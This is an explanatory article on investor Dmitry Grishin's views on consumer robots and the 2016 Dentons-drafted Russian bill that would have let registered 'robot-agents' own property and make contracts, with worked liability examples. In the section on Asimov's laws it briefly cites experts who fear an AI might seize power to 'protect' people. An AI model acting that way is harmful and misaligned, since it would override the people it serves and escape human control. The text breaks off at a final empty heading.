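# Dmitry Grishin's public views on robots, AI and the legal status of robots

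## Who is Dmitry Grishin, and what did Grishin expect from robots?

In December 2016 Dmitry Grishin, a Russian internet entrepreneur and investor, proposed a draft law that would have let some robots own property and make contracts in their own names. His investment fund, Grishin Robotics, had commissioned the text from the international law firm Dentons.

Legal systems generally distinguish between those who can hold rights and the things they hold rights over. Legal personality is the capacity to hold rights and duties in one's own name. Someone who has it can own a flat, sign a lease, sue a neighbour and be sued. Human beings have legal personality, and so do companies. Lawyers call an organisation with this capacity a legal entity. If a company borrows from a bank, for example, the company owes the money, and the bank ordinarily cannot collect it from the shareholders.

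Things have no such capacity. A car or a dog is property and cannot own anything. Robots also count as things, and Kremlyov and Vimyatnina write in *Legal aspects in the legislation of robotics* that people today see a robot as a thing to buy or disconnect. If a delivery robot knocks down a pedestrian, the pedestrian cannot sue the robot, which has no money anyway, and has to sue the person or company that owned, used or built it. If the robot had legal personality, the pedestrian could claim against the robot itself and whatever property it held.

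According to Kremlyov and Vimyatnina, who rely on a report by the news outlet Meduza, Grishin likened robots to animals because artificial intelligence has no emotions but can act independently, and to legal entities because a robot is also a "special legal design". The comparisons cover property that moves by itself and a holder of rights that isn't alive. The 2016 draft kept both ideas, treating robots as property and as agents, as TheLawyerMag reported in *Global giant ponders role of Russian robots*. That article also misleadingly presents the draft as work done for a government, but Dentons (2017) names Grishin Robotics as the client.

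### Career and fund

Grishin trained in robotics before he made money from the internet. He grew up among engineers who worked on secret Soviet military projects. MIT Technology Review's *Dmitry Grishin, 34* traces his interest to seeing his first Western video recorder, at about 12, and the mechanism that drew the tape inside. He also admired Lunokhod 2, the Soviet vehicle that operators on Earth drove across the Moon in 1973. He earned his degree from the Faculty of Robotics and Complex Automation at Moscow State Technical University.

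Grishin found work in software. In 2000 he joined Molotok.ru, a Russian copy of eBay, where he saved money by buying equipment from failed American internet firms, including $100,000 networking devices for $5,000. The financier Yuri Milner merged Molotok with other struggling web projects and made Grishin, then 24, chief executive. The merged company became Mail.ru Group, which ran e-mail, chat, games and a social network and raised $912 million on the stock market in 2010.

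In June 2012 Grishin put $25 million of his own money into Grishin Robotics, a New York venture fund for young companies making robots for daily life, according to the Associated Press' *Russian Internet CEO launches robotics fund in US* (2012). This was about 15 percent of his net worth, according to the figure he gave MIT Technology Review. Each investment was half a million dollars or less. The first went to Double Robotics, which makes telepresence robots. These have a screen and camera on wheels, which someone steers from far away to be present remotely in a room.

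Grishin stepped down as chief executive of Mail.ru in October 2016, two months before the robot proposal, but stayed on as chairman. East-West Digital News' *From EU to Russia, lawmakers call for robot legislation* attributes the draft to the chairman of Mail.ru Group and founder of Grishin Robotics. He remained chairman until 11 May 2022, when the company, by then called VK, announced his resignation in *Change to the Board of Directors* (2022). Five other directors had left that March, according to Interfax's *VK cofounder Dmitry Grishin steps down as chairman*.

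When Grishin proposed rules for robots, he owned stakes in companies that sold them. That is a reason to look at what he had been telling investors and journalists in the years before, though it doesn't make his proposal wrong.

### What Grishin expected in 2012–2014

Grishin's argument started from the low price of parts. In *Dmitry Grishin on the robots of the future*, he told Dillow (2013) that the manufacturer of a $200 chair could now add a one-dollar sensor, barely changing the price, and collect data on whether anyone was sitting in it. Cheap parts also made it easier for small start-ups to build robots. In Robohub's *Dmitry Grishin on evaluating robotic investment opportunities* (2013), he said such a company could hardly have begun ten or twenty years earlier, but three to five engineers could now make prototypes on a 3D printer, test them with users and revise them.

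Grishin did not think cheap parts were enough. In an interview that appeared in Salon's *Russian internet mogul* (2013), he listed what a hardware company has to handle and a software company doesn't: factories, packaging, getting goods into shops, and returns of broken products. He also thought low cost did not create demand. Computers had become cheap while most people still had no idea what to do with what he called "this strange box", and it took games and other good applications to get them into homes.

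Grishin saw robots as an extension of the internet into physical objects. In an e-mail quoted in RUSSOFT's *From Russia, With Robotics* (2013), he wrote that information technology had leapt ahead for two decades while the offline world had seen "no revolutionary breakthroughs". He expected this to change in two steps. First, sensors would be everywhere, with new uses for the data they collect; his example was Nest, the maker of a smart thermostat. Some time later, sensors would be combined with actuators, the motors and other parts that move something, so that a device could open a door as well as detect someone standing at it.

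Grishin expected every robot to be online eventually. He told Dillow that iRobot, the American company behind the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner, had made one of its biggest mistakes by leaving the Roomba offline. If Roombas were connected, each could share what it learned with the others, and all of them would keep improving. This is about as close as Grishin came in these years to a view on machine learning, and he was not talking about machines with general intelligence.

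Grishin gave priority to consumer robots, meaning robots sold to ordinary people for home or personal use, even though governments and industry bought far more unmanned machines than households did. He also called them personal robots. "If people don't see a technology they won't believe in it," he said, though he admitted this theory might be wrong. He argued that once robots were in homes, journalists would write about them, children would play with them and be inspired, and money would follow. His evidence was iRobot, which he credited with drawing more attention to robotics than pretty much all the industrial robot companies of the previous 30 years. In March 2014 he was still stressing that he invested only in consumer robotics, according to The Next Web's *Rise of the (consumer) robots* (2014).

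One company is weak evidence for a theory of how technologies spread, and the theory is more about attention than sales. At a Moscow panel that Grishin opened in late 2013, Alexander Lopota, director of a Russian state robotics centre, pointed out that industry and defence still accounted for most of the spending, though he expected a mass market once robots were both cheap and reliable. Robohub's *Russia looks inward and outward at Moscow's 2013 Open Innovations Forum* (2013) records the exchange and quotes Grishin as saying, "I am skeptical of government helping to improve robotics." He was answering a question about funding, and would have limited the state to early seed money and left the rest to private investors. That view is compatible with wanting the state to write rules on liability, but his wariness of state involvement makes the 2016 proposal for a draft law more interesting.

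Grishin drew practical rules for start-ups from his consumer-first theory. He was already arguing in Robohub's *Grishin Robotics with Dmitry Grishin* (2012) that a robot should be simple and meet a need. When he judged a company, he first asked what practical problem it wanted to solve, then about the size of the market and the team. He complained that too many founders had "some super cool technology" and no plan for it. The Roomba was again his model, because iRobot had found buyers for existing technology.

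Grishin also wanted robots that could sell for less than $2,000. He told Dillow that a robot should cost no more than a MacBook, since at $10,000 it costs as much as a car. His own portfolio was priced within that limit. Swivl, a robotic video device for online teaching, cost $199, and the Double Robotics machine cost $1,999 according to RUSSOFT, though MIT Technology Review gives its price as $2,500.

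Grishin said he "absolutely" did not believe in humanoid robots for the near future, because they cost thousands of dollars that nobody would pay and did not solve a particular problem. He expected robots to be everywhere, at home and at work, but not to look like people.

Grishin expected self-driving cars to spread more slowly than many enthusiasts did. He told Robohub that people and infrastructure change slowly at first and then quickly, as they had with railways and the first cars, and that any robot that depends heavily on both will go through a hybrid period. He mentioned a Mercedes that could park itself but still needed a driver. He thought self-driving and human-driven cars would share the roads for "maybe ten or twenty years" before the two merged.

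### Later statements and the fund's change of direction

In April 2016 Grishin Robotics announced a second fund of $100 million, this time mostly from outside investors. Its scope extended well beyond household robots to AI and data analytics, robots that work beside people in factories and warehouses, and connected industrial equipment, according to East-West Digital News' *Dmitry Grishin raises second fund to "pursue trillion-dollar opportunity"*. None of the first fund's twelve companies had yet produced an exit, the sale or stock-market listing through which a venture investor gets paid. Industrial investments aren't strictly incompatible with the consumer-first theory, but the wider scope suggests that Grishin no longer thought consumer robots alone could support a fund.

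Grishin kept the rest of the argument. The announcement, which Tobe (2016) quotes in *Grishin Robotics launches new $100M hardware fund*, contrasted single-purpose devices with the popular picture of a multi-functional humanoid and described the purpose of robotics as getting rid of "dirty, dull & dangerous" tasks. That month Grishin also gave an interview to the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, which Climateer Investing's *Mail.ru's Dmitry Grishin Doubles Down on Robotics With New $100 Million Fund* (2016) reprints in part. He said his main lesson from four years of investing was that a robot should do one job, because even cleaning a house or feeding a pet is very difficult. He expected universal robots to come later, just as smartphones came after years in which people carried separate phones, cameras and music players. He said of the market as a whole that "it's still very early days."

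After the draft law, Grishin said less in public about robots. In July 2018 the fund joined Epic Games, whose Unreal Engine software builds realistic virtual worlds, to look for start-ups that train and test robots in simulation. In Cowley (2018), *Grishin Robotics aims to accelerate the future with Epic Games' Unreal Engine*, Grishin said that the partnership anticipated "the future integration of robots into humans' daily lives" and that the industry carried many risks, meaning risks to investors and founders. He does not give a view on job losses in any of these interviews and announcements.

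The fund moved away from robots. In *Grishin Robotics*, a directory entry on Village, the fund describes its interests as online gaming, productivity tools, food technology, digital fitness and education. Village also lists deals in 2021 and 2022, including a $10 million round for the start-up Club Feast in May 2021 and a $1 million round for LF.Group in September 2022.

### How the forecasts stand

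Grishin's doubts about humanoids have held up well so far, though the question is more debated now than it was in 2013. In McKinsey's *The turning point for real-world robotics*, MIT roboticist Daniela Rus still thinks specialised robots are likelier in the near term because humanoids are so complex. Gill Pratt, who runs Toyota's research institute, sees real progress as AI improves the machines' "brains", but warns in the institute's *Humanoid Robots Hit a Turning Point as Their Brains Catch Up* that weak reasoning, scarce data and hype are still obstacles to large-scale use. In Deccan Herald's *Robotics pioneer says the field has lost its way*, iRobot co-founder Rodney Brooks is harsher and predicts "a trough of disappointment" after the present boom. The article also quotes a researcher, Chris Paxton, who disagrees with Brooks.

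A humanoid that sold well in a few years' time would not really refute Grishin's forecast. "The near future" has no end date, and in his 2016 smartphone comparison he already allowed for universal machines once the single-purpose ones had matured. The forecast is sensible but hard to disprove. AI could undermine one of his reasons for it, that humanoids solve no particular problem. A machine that can learn many household tasks does not need to be built for a particular problem, though buyers would still have to be able to afford it.

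The rule about price has no date either, and the best available test is which investments made money for the fund. Village names three exits: Ring, a video doorbell company that Amazon bought for $1 billion; Eero, a maker of home wi-fi equipment that Amazon also bought; and Spin, a personal-transport company that Ford bought. Ring and Eero fit the advice to sell connected household devices that do one thing, and the prediction that sensing would come before acting. But few people would call a doorbell or a wi-fi router a robot. The trillion-dollar figure also came to cover more than robots. In 2013 Grishin applied it to robotics, but by 2016 the fund was applying it to all the markets that cheap components, smartphones and connectivity would open up by 2020.

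The comparison with the internet looks like the weakest part of Grishin's reasoning. Brooks treats the move from a solidly engineered product to mass adoption as a stage with its own timescale, and notes that an extra copy of software costs nothing to make. That is partly why e-mail could reach millions of Russians within a decade. But somebody has to build, ship and repair every additional robot, as Grishin himself had told interviewers.

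The 2013 forecast about cars was for ten or twenty years ahead, which means 2023 to 2033, so that period has not ended. The German engineer Ernst Dickmanns had a self-driving car on European roads in 1987, and the Deccan Herald article points out that people still drive.

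## Why did Grishin want a law before robots became common?

Grishin proposed his law eight months after he told an interviewer that the robot market was still young. His reported remarks from December 2016 are mostly about what kind of thing a robot is and whom the state should punish when robots do harm. The two lawyers who wrote the draft made the fullest argument for legislating early.

Grishin's remarks come from three second-hand accounts. Kremlyov and Vimyatnina rely on an article that Meduza published on 17 December 2016, and East-West Digital News relies on the business daily Vedomosti. *Problems of Legal Regulation of Robotics and Artificial Intelligence in Russia* (Baranov, Mamychev and colleagues, 2018) names no source. All three accounts are in English, so the words they attribute to Grishin are translations, and they differ on important points.

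### How Grishin and Dentons presented the draft

Vladislav Arkhipov and Victor Naumov wrote the text for Grishin Robotics. Both taught law at Saint Petersburg State University and worked in Dentons' Russian intellectual property and information technology practice, which Naumov headed. The title of Dentons' announcement began "Lawyers and science fiction".

The two lawyers later published the whole draft in a journal article, Arkhipov and Naumov (2017), *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Devices in Legal Context*. They wrote that they wanted to start a discussion among experts about how the law could already deal with robots, so that Russia would be ready when the technology spread into everyday life. They did not claim the draft was fit for use in lawmaking as it stood.

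The trade press made the draft law sound more official than its drafters did. Australasian Lawyer's *A law firm has composed a draft law for Russia* reported that the draft had gone to Russian scientific and academic institutions for comment, which fits the drafters' account. It also reported that the government aimed to enact the draft early the next year, which does not fit their account. East-West Digital News reported that in February 2017 Vyacheslav Volodin, the speaker of the lower house of parliament, said Russia could adopt robot laws by 2022.

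Grishin's stakes in robot companies do not show why he paid for the draft. Baranov and colleagues report that he wanted developers to be held responsible for robots that can injure people, and such a rule could have been expensive for companies he had invested in.

### Animals and companies

Grishin's comparison of robots with animals is based on the ability of both to act independently. If a dog bites a postman without being told to, the law still treats the dog as property, not as a person, and its owner pays for the harm. The comparison therefore supports treating a machine that acts unpredictably as property, as long as a human or company is responsible for it.

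The comparison with animals is less useful for deciding how to divide the blame. Nobody designs a dog, whereas a robot has a manufacturer, a programmer and perhaps a firm that services it, and any of them may have caused the accident. A software update can also change the behaviour of thousands of robots overnight. One of the main reasons for giving animals special treatment, such as laws against cruelty, is that they suffer. Grishin himself stressed that robots have no emotions, so this reason does not apply to them. Baranov and colleagues similarly write that a robot has neither self-awareness nor emotions and differs "even from animals in this regard".

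Arkhipov and Naumov explain the theory behind the comparison with companies. While drafting, they paid particular attention to the fiction theory of the legal entity, which holds that a company has rights only because the legal order created it as a holder of rights. A company has no body or feelings, yet it can own a warehouse. If that is acceptable, the lack of a mind cannot by itself stop a legislature from letting a robot own property.

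However, legislatures had practical reasons for giving companies this status. It lets people pool money and limits what each of them can lose. The analogy shows that lawmakers could do the same for robots, but someone still has to show what they would gain by it. Companies also differ from robots because human directors and employees make their decisions, so a court can usually find a person who signed the contract or ignored the warning. Autonomous robots are difficult precisely because there may be no such person.

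Summaries of Grishin's position differ. According to Baranov and colleagues, Grishin held that intelligent machines cannot be subjects of law, meaning holders of rights and duties, because they have no emotions, and should be objects of law, as animals are. This is hard to reconcile with the 2016 draft, in which robots with their own property, called robot-agents, could make contracts and answer for their debts. It is also hard to reconcile with the company analogy, since companies have no emotions either. Perhaps Grishin meant the animal comparison for ordinary robots and the company comparison for robot-agents, which is roughly how the draft divides them. Kremlyov and Vimyatnina's summary is consistent with this reading but does not state it.

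### Asimov's laws and the four crimes

Grishin also cited Isaac Asimov, the American science fiction writer, whose 1942 story "Runaround" contains three laws of robotics. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the other two. According to East-West Digital News, Grishin said these laws could be relevant to applying the statute in practice. Kremlyov and Vimyatnina report that he described them as a basis of his concept.

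Asimov's laws are instructions for robots, but a legislature can only instruct people. It can forbid engineers to build a certain machine and fine those who do. The closest provision in the draft similarly bans giving civilian robots functions knowingly intended to harm people or break the law. This covers only part of Asimov's first law. A care robot that failed to call an ambulance would break the first law through inaction, but its maker would not have broken the ban. Taken literally, the second law would cause problems for property owners, because a stranger could order a delivery robot to hand over its parcel.

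Kremlyov and Vimyatnina say that Asimov's laws do not exist legally. They mention experts who consider the laws unsafe because an artificial intelligence might seize power to protect people from harm. Surov (2024), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, writes that there are fundamental difficulties in putting the laws into practice. The laws gave Grishin a well-known way to say that human safety comes first, but a court would have needed something much more exact.

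According to both summaries, Grishin named four situations that should lead to criminal prosecution, but the wording differs between the two.

| | East-West Digital News | Kremlyov and Vimyatnina |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Creating a killer robot specifically to commit a crime | Creating a robot to commit offences |
| 2 | Deactivating software and hardware that block harm to humans | Switching off a function described as "infliction of harm to a person" |
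| 3 | Building a robot capable of harming humans | Creating a robot without that function |
| 4 | Building a robot that cannot "understand" that people can use it to cause harm | Creating a robot without realising that people can use it to cause harm |

Read literally, Kremlyov and Vimyatnina's English version of the second item makes it a crime to switch off a robot's ability to hurt people. They almost certainly left out a word such as "blocking", and East-West Digital News gives a version that makes sense. With the same correction, their third item bans robots that lack a safety block. That is much narrower than a ban on building any robot "capable" of causing harm, which would cover self-driving cars and probably robot lawnmowers.

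The fourth item is the most uncertain. In one version, the maker fails to realise how people could misuse the machine, which resembles ordinary negligence. In the other, the robot itself fails to understand, and it's hard to see how any manufacturer in 2016 could have complied. People have to be able to know in advance what a criminal law forbids, so these differences matter.

None of the four crimes appears in the draft that Arkhipov and Naumov published. It amends only the Civil Code and attaches no criminal penalty to the ban on harmful functions. The drafters left changes to the Criminal Code for a later stage, so Grishin may have been describing a wider plan than the text he had paid for. Some of that plan would have overlapped with existing law. Baranov and colleagues note that the Russian article on murder already lets a court treat a robot that kills someone as its owner's weapon,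 though they want special articles on crimes committed with robots. Grishin's first offence would also have allowed courts to prosecute someone for building such a weapon before anybody had used it.

### The drafters' argument about timing

Arkhipov and Naumov write that states were very late to regulate cars and aviation, and then the internet. Russians had been using the internet on a mass scale for more than fifteen years, and by 2017 legislators were passing rules very quickly, but the rules looked more like patches than a balanced system.

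They expect robots to make this worse. They think technology develops exponentially, while a new branch of law needs slow work and long discussion between lawyers, engineers and others, so the time left for writing good rules keeps shrinking. A Tesla had already crossed the United States on autopilot in 2015, and surgeons were using the da Vinci robot for very complex operations. A robotic arm had also killed a worker at a Volkswagen plant in 2015, and a Tesla driver had died in a crash while the car was on autopilot. No special law settled who was responsible for what a robot did or failed to do. The two lawyers concluded that once that problem was widespread, it would be too late to regulate anything.

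They give two signs that it is time to start. One is that a problem could become widespread. The other is that machines are leaving the specialised settings where people have used them so far. They argue that an advanced computer-controlled machine tool hardly differs in principle from a robot, but it stands in a factory, which is physically and legally a separate place. If similar machines spread through the rest of life, rules become much more urgent. This fits Grishin's interest in consumer robots, since a household robot works among children and visitors who have had no safety training.

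The accidents fit the drafters' argument less well. The Volkswagen worker died in a factory, the kind of separate place where the drafters think existing arrangements more or less cope. The Tesla crash happened on a public road, but the driver had received "numerous warnings", according to the headline of the Reuters report they cite. That makes it a case about a person relying too much on a machine as well as about an autonomous machine.

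The drafters' historical examples also show that lawmakers are often late, but not that late rules fail, which their argument needs. Countries did end up with driving licences, compulsory insurance and air-traffic control. The drafters criticise the quality of the result in only one of their three examples, the internet. I would argue for haste differently, based on the drafters' own materials. People who are injured before the rules exist may have nobody they can clearly sue, and good rules ten years later won't help them.

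That reason supports clear rules on liability, but it gives much weaker support to treating robots as holders of rights. Arkhipov and Naumov more or less concede this when they write that the legal personality of robots is quite possibly not yet a pressing practical question. They still thought it worth working out in advance, partly for the sake of legal theory.

Baranov and colleagues also saw competition between states as a reason to hurry. They warned that if Russia delayed, other countries would write the rules and later impose them on those that lagged behind.

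Lawmakers who legislate early may choose the wrong categories and then find them hard to change. Kremlyov and Vimyatnina, who favoured a register of robots, warned that hasty changes to the law tend to work badly. Such changes may solve a local problem while contradicting other rules, and they leave behind terms that do not match how the technology works. The German engineering association VDMA, whose members include Siemens and the robot maker Kuka, had made a similar complaint about a European Parliament motion of May 2016 on "electronic persons", which it considered premature and too complicated, according to International Business Times.

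The drafters replied that they had written a starting point for debate. They had deliberately chosen a simplified model, and their definition of a robot would apply only until parliament passed a special robotics law. They also proposed starting with a national strategy, followed by a basic law on robotics, then amendments to the codes and industry-specific laws, and finally detailed regulations from individual ministries.

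This answers much of the objection, since a discussion paper is not legally binding. But the draft consists of Civil Code amendments, which belong to the third step of that sequence. The drafters also said their main aim was to set the direction of the expert debate, and a poorly chosen category can do some damage to that debate even if parliament never votes on the draft.

### Was it the first in the world?

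According to Kremlyov and Vimyatnina, Grishin considered his concept the first of its kind in the world. They doubted this because others had been discussing similar and more detailed proposals for years. Dentons called the text the first robotics bill in Russia in its 2017 press release. A later Dentons release used the words "in the world" only for a model international convention that the firm's lawyers drafted in 2017.

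South Korea passed a robot law eight years before Grishin's proposal. In 2007 its government was working on an ethical code with a 12-member task force that included scientists, doctors and psychologists, according to *Robots face the law in South Korea* (2007). The *Intelligent Robots Development and Distribution Promotion Act* (2008) followed the next March. It defines an intelligent robot as a mechanical device that perceives its surroundings, discerns circumstances and moves of its own accord, a definition close to the Russian drafters' own.

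The Korean Act had a different purpose, though. The version in force in December 2016 required the government to make a five-year plan for the industry, allowed special robot investment companies, and provided for "robotlands" with exhibition halls. It also let the government issue an ethics charter for people who develop, make and use robots. The heaviest penalty, up to five years in prison, was for mismanaging the assets of a robot investment company. The Act did not give robots rights or settle who pays when a robot injures somebody.

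Grishin's claim is wrong if he meant that his was the first law about robots, and his was only a proposal. It is more plausible that nobody had earlier drafted civil-code articles giving robots their own status, but the Korean Act isn't enough to tell. *Aspectos éticos y legales del uso de la inteligencia artificial*, a comparison of Russian, European and American law, describes the "Grishin law" as potentially the most courageous in world practice, which is a judgment about its boldness, not about whether it came first.

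South Korea's experience shows that a country can promote its robot industry first and still legislate on liability later. The list of articles in its current Act (Ministry of Trade, Industry and Resources, 2025) includes provisions on damage liability, safety certification for outdoor mobile robots and compulsory insurance, none of which were in the Act in 2016. The list doesn't show how well these provisions work.

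## What legal status would the draft have given robots?

The 2016 draft would have left most robots as property, but owners could have turned some into robot-agents, which could hold assets and make contracts in their own names. Arkhipov and Naumov published the full text in 2017 while they were still revising it, so the published text may differ from the version Dentons announced in December 2016.

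Some descriptions of the draft differ from the printed text, which suggests that more than one version circulated. Gadzhiev and Voinikanis (2018), in *Can a Robot Be a Subject of Law?*, describe a general rule that applies company law by analogy when a robot-agent is a party to a contract, and property law when it is being transferred. TheLawyerMag reported something similar. The printed text has only a narrower analogy, between the person who controls a robot-agent and the top governing body of a company. The drafters' summary also mentions categories for household, medical and transport robots that are not in the printed articles.

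Gadzhiev and Voinikanis write that the drafters ultimately aimed for a debate among experts, not a change in the law. TheLawyerMag and Australasian Lawyer wrongly reported that the Russian government aimed to enact the draft early the following year.

### Ordinary robots and robot-agents

The draft defines a robot as a device that can act, determine its actions and assess their consequences using information from its surroundings, without full human control. This probably excludes the Double Robotics telepresence machine, because a person steers it. A robot vacuum cleaner chooses its own route, but it's debatable whether it assesses the consequences of its actions.

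Article 138 of the draft applies the general rules on property to an ordinary robot unless another law provides otherwise, so people can buy, lease and scrap it like a car. If the robot orders goods, the order counts as an act of its possessor, the person or company that lawfully uses it as owner or under a lease. Lawyers already took a similar approach to automated contracts. The official commentary on a 2005 United Nations convention on electronic communications, which Gadzhiev and Voinikanis cite, attributes a computer's operations to the person or company on whose behalf it runs.

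Under the draft, a robot-agent would have assets separate from its owner's and would be liable for its debts with those assets. It could acquire rights and take on duties in its own name, and it could take part in civil proceedings in cases set by law. If it rented a charging bay, for example, the robot-agent itself would owe the rent. It would still have an owner, who could lease it to somebody else.

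The printed text of the draft puts robot-agents in a new chapter of their own, and the drafters write of a "special limited" legal personality with parallels to that of companies. *Ethical and legal aspects of the use of artificial intelligence* (Vasiliev et al., 2019) goes further and describes robot-agents as having the status of legal entities.

The draft's rules on robots cover software only if it is part of the information system of a separate device meant to carry out physical actions autonomously. A program that trades shares from a server is therefore excluded, even if it can act and assess consequences without full human control. Similar software inside a delivery robot could be covered.

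This limit suits a fund that invested in hardware, but it suits the idea of a robot-agent less well. A robot-agent differs from an ordinary robot mainly in that it can make contracts in its own name, which does not require a physical body. The drafters seem to have recognized this. According to Vasiliev and colleagues, the drafters suggested in another work that special legal personality could be useful for trade through internet bots.

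It is also unclear how the exclusion applies to a robot whose decisions come from a remote server. A court would have to decide whether the server was part of the robot's information system. The drafters' summary mentions remote and distributed systems, but the printed articles have no rule on them.

### How a robot would become a robot-agent

Under the draft, a robot would gain legal capacity in two steps. First, its manufacturer would enter the model in a state register of robot-agents. The register would list models, not individual machines, so one entry could cover thousands of identical delivery robots. Then the owner of a particular robot would publicly declare that it had started to operate as a robot-agent. The robot would have legal capacity from that moment, and until then its possessor would be responsible for what it did.

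Article 127.1 made registration voluntary, and a robot whose model was not on the register would have remained ordinary property. Only the manufacturer could register a model, so an owner could not obtain robot-agent status alone. TheLawyerMag reported that registration was "mandatory" for a robot to become a robot-agent, which is correct but could easily be misread as meaning that every robot had to be registered.

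If a robot's model comes off the register, the robot's owner becomes liable to third parties for what it does, subject to any contract between the owner and the possessor. The printed text does not settle what happens to the robot's money or its unfinished contracts. It leaves the form of the public declaration, and any further conditions for suspending or ending the status, to a future law on robotics.

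Owners and possessors may not alter the registered model. If they do, they must suspend the robot until the register reflects the change. They may adjust the settings of the robot's software and databases, which the draft treats as ordinary management, but they may not change what the robot can do. This distinction is workable for a machine with fixed functions but much harder to apply to one that learns, because new data may give it an ability that nobody deliberately installed.

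### What a robot-agent could and could not do

Under the draft, a robot-agent could take part only in kinds of activity permitted by the responsible authority, which would have been the Russian government until parliament passed a special robotics law. The government could also add restrictions within a permitted activity. The draft doesn't list any permitted activities, so, read literally, it would have barred robot-agents from doing business until the government produced a list.

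A robot-agent would still have been under human control. Unless the owner and possessor agreed otherwise, the possessor would manage it by changing its settings. The possessor could bring in other people to do this but would remain responsible for them.

The robot-agent could act for itself or as someone's representative. To make it a representative, the owner or possessor had to announce this publicly and put an electronically signed record in the robot's information system. They also had to let anyone dealing with the robot see the extent of its authority before making a contract. Without the announcement and the signed record, the robot-agent would be acting on its own behalf, and a customer would have a claim against the robot's assets but not directly against the company behind it.

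The draft would have required every robot-agent to have an emergency function for legal conflicts that its software could not resolve. Suppose a delivery robot brings the wrong parcel and cannot handle the customer's demand for compensation. The customer could trigger the function, which would pause legal relations between the customer and the robot until its owner or possessor, whether a person or a company, stepped in. A customer who triggered it without good reason would have to pay for any resulting losses. The draft sets no deadline for stepping in, so a customer with a genuine complaint might wait a long time.

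Robot-agents could not represent themselves in court or before the police. Only a person or company that owned the robot-agent could do so. This excludes a business that leases the robot, even though it might know far more about the dispute than the owner. If the owner were another robot-agent, which Article 127.2 allows, nobody could represent the robot. The same article has a fallback for cases where nobody can tell who owns or possesses a robot-agent, which names the last person or company known for certain to have done so, but it would not apply here because the owner would be known.

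Article 138's ban on harmful functions covers both kinds of civilian robots. It applies to maintenance and use as well as manufacture, so an owner who fitted a weapon to a delivery robot would violate it.

The draft also allowed for industry bodies that could write codes of conduct binding on owners, possessors and "robot-agents themselves". These bodies could enforce a code on robots by changing the robots' software settings. This is the closest the printed text comes to Asimov's idea of laws that apply to the machine, although in practice a person would still have to change the settings.

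### Who would pay when something went wrong?

The draft's liability rules depend on whether the robot-agent is acting as a party to a contract or causing harm as a piece of property. Under Article 127.3, the owner and possessor are liable for a robot-agent's actions only to the extent of the property they have given it to possess or use. Physical harm from dangerous machines falls under a separate rule that was already in Russian law.

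That rule covers sources of increased danger, a category of hazardous things and activities such as cars, explosives and high-voltage electricity. Under Article 1079 of the *Civil Code of the Russian Federation, Part Two*, the possessor of such a source must pay for the harm it causes, even without being at fault. Russia was among the first countries to adopt such a rule, in its Civil Code of 1922, according to Gadzhiev and Voinikanis. The possessor escapes liability by proving that force majeure (an overwhelming outside event) caused the harm or that the victim intended it. If someone steals the dangerous object, the thief pays, though a court can also hold the possessor liable if the possessor's carelessness made the theft possible.

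The draft would have added robots to Article 1079. A robot would count as a source of increased danger if its design or software settings made harm more likely because people could not fully control it. By definition, no robot is under full human control, so whether a robot qualifies would depend on how much more likely the harm has to be, and the draft sets no threshold. A heavy delivery robot on a crowded pavement would probably qualify, but a robot vacuum cleaner probably would not.

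#### A broken contract

Suppose a courier company owns a delivery robot-agent that holds 100,000 roubles. The robot agrees in its own name to carry a shop's goods to a trade fair. The robot never arrives, and the shop loses 300,000 roubles.

The robot-agent is liable for the debt with its own assets, so the shop can collect 100,000 roubles. If the company has handed over nothing else, the shop loses the remaining 200,000. If the company had properly authorised the robot as its representative, the contract would have been between the shop and the company, and the shop could have claimed the full 300,000 from the company.

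The wording is harder to apply when the robot uses other property. The robot's "separate" assets belong to the robot, whereas the cap on the company's liability refers to things that the company still owns and has let the robot use. If the company had also lent the robot a refrigerated trailer worth 150,000 roubles, the shop could arguably recover 250,000: 100,000 from the robot and up to 150,000 from the company. It's also unclear whether the robot's body counts towards the cap. The company owns the body, but it's odd to say that the company has handed the robot over to itself. If the machine was worth 400,000 roubles and a court counted it, the shop could recover everything.

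The printed text sets no minimum for a robot-agent's assets and does not require anyone to tell customers how much it holds. The government could have added such requirements under Article 127.6, which let it set conditions for robot-agents and their owners. Without them, a shop would have had little way of knowing that a robot-agent signing a contract worth 300,000 roubles had only 100,000 to cover it.

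#### An injured passer-by

A week later the same robot, which now has no money, knocks down a passer-by. Medical treatment and lost wages come to 500,000 roubles.

If the robot is a source of increased danger, the courier company has to pay as its possessor, even if the company did nothing wrong. On the most natural reading, the company owes the full 500,000 roubles, because Article 127.3 refers such cases to Article 1079, which has no cap linked to the robot's assets. If the company had leased the robot from a finance firm, the company would still have to pay, not the finance firm. Gross negligence by the passer-by could reduce the sum, but the existing Code does not let a court refuse all compensation for an injury to health on that ground.

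The draft does not explicitly rule out the cap here, so the company could argue that it applies. The addition to Article 1079 excludes cases in which robot-agents act as holders of rights and make transactions in their own names, and the robot was carrying out such a transaction when it hit the passer-by. The drafters probably meant to exclude only claims like the shop's, since the passer-by had no contract with anybody. But Vasiliev and colleagues are right that the drafters did not clearly separate a robot's liability as a legal entity from liability for it as property. If the company won this argument, the passer-by might get nothing, because the shop had already taken the 100,000 roubles.

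A lighter and slower robot might not be a source of increased danger. Article 127.3 makes the possessor liable "in accordance with" Article 1079 whenever the liability arises from the robot's nature as property, but Article 1079 covers only sources of increased danger. A court would have to decide whether to extend the no-fault rule to such a robot or require proof of fault.

#### When the maker pays

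In both cases the company could avoid liability by proving that the cause lay with whoever developed, built or serviced the robot. That business would then be liable regardless of fault. If a faulty software update had made the robot miss the trade fair, the shop could perhaps claim the full 300,000 roubles from the developer, because the cap mentions only owners and possessors. The draft has no rule for dividing liability if a programming error and poor servicing both contributed, although the existing Code makes people who jointly cause harm jointly liable.

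This defence would have given the possessor of a robot-agent an advantage over the possessor of a car. Article 1079 does not list a manufacturing defect as an excuse, so when a car's brakes fail, its possessor generally has to compensate the victim and then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. The same would have applied to an ordinary robot, because Article 127.3 covers only robot-agents. Turning a robot into a robot-agent could therefore have protected its possessor even from some claims for physical injury, leaving the victim to pursue a manufacturer that might be abroad or bankrupt.

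#### Robots that possess other robots

The largest gap arises when one robot-agent possesses another. The addition to Article 1079 makes the possessing robot-agent liable without fault for harm from a dangerous activity. Suppose the courier company sets up a second robot-agent as a dispatcher, gives it 100,000 roubles and leases the delivery robot to it under a registered contract. The dispatcher is now the possessor, so the passer-by's claim for 500,000 roubles is against a machine that can pay only 100,000. The government could have prevented this by barring robot-agents from possessing dangerous machines, but the printed draft did not require it to.

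## Has the case for robot legal status held up?

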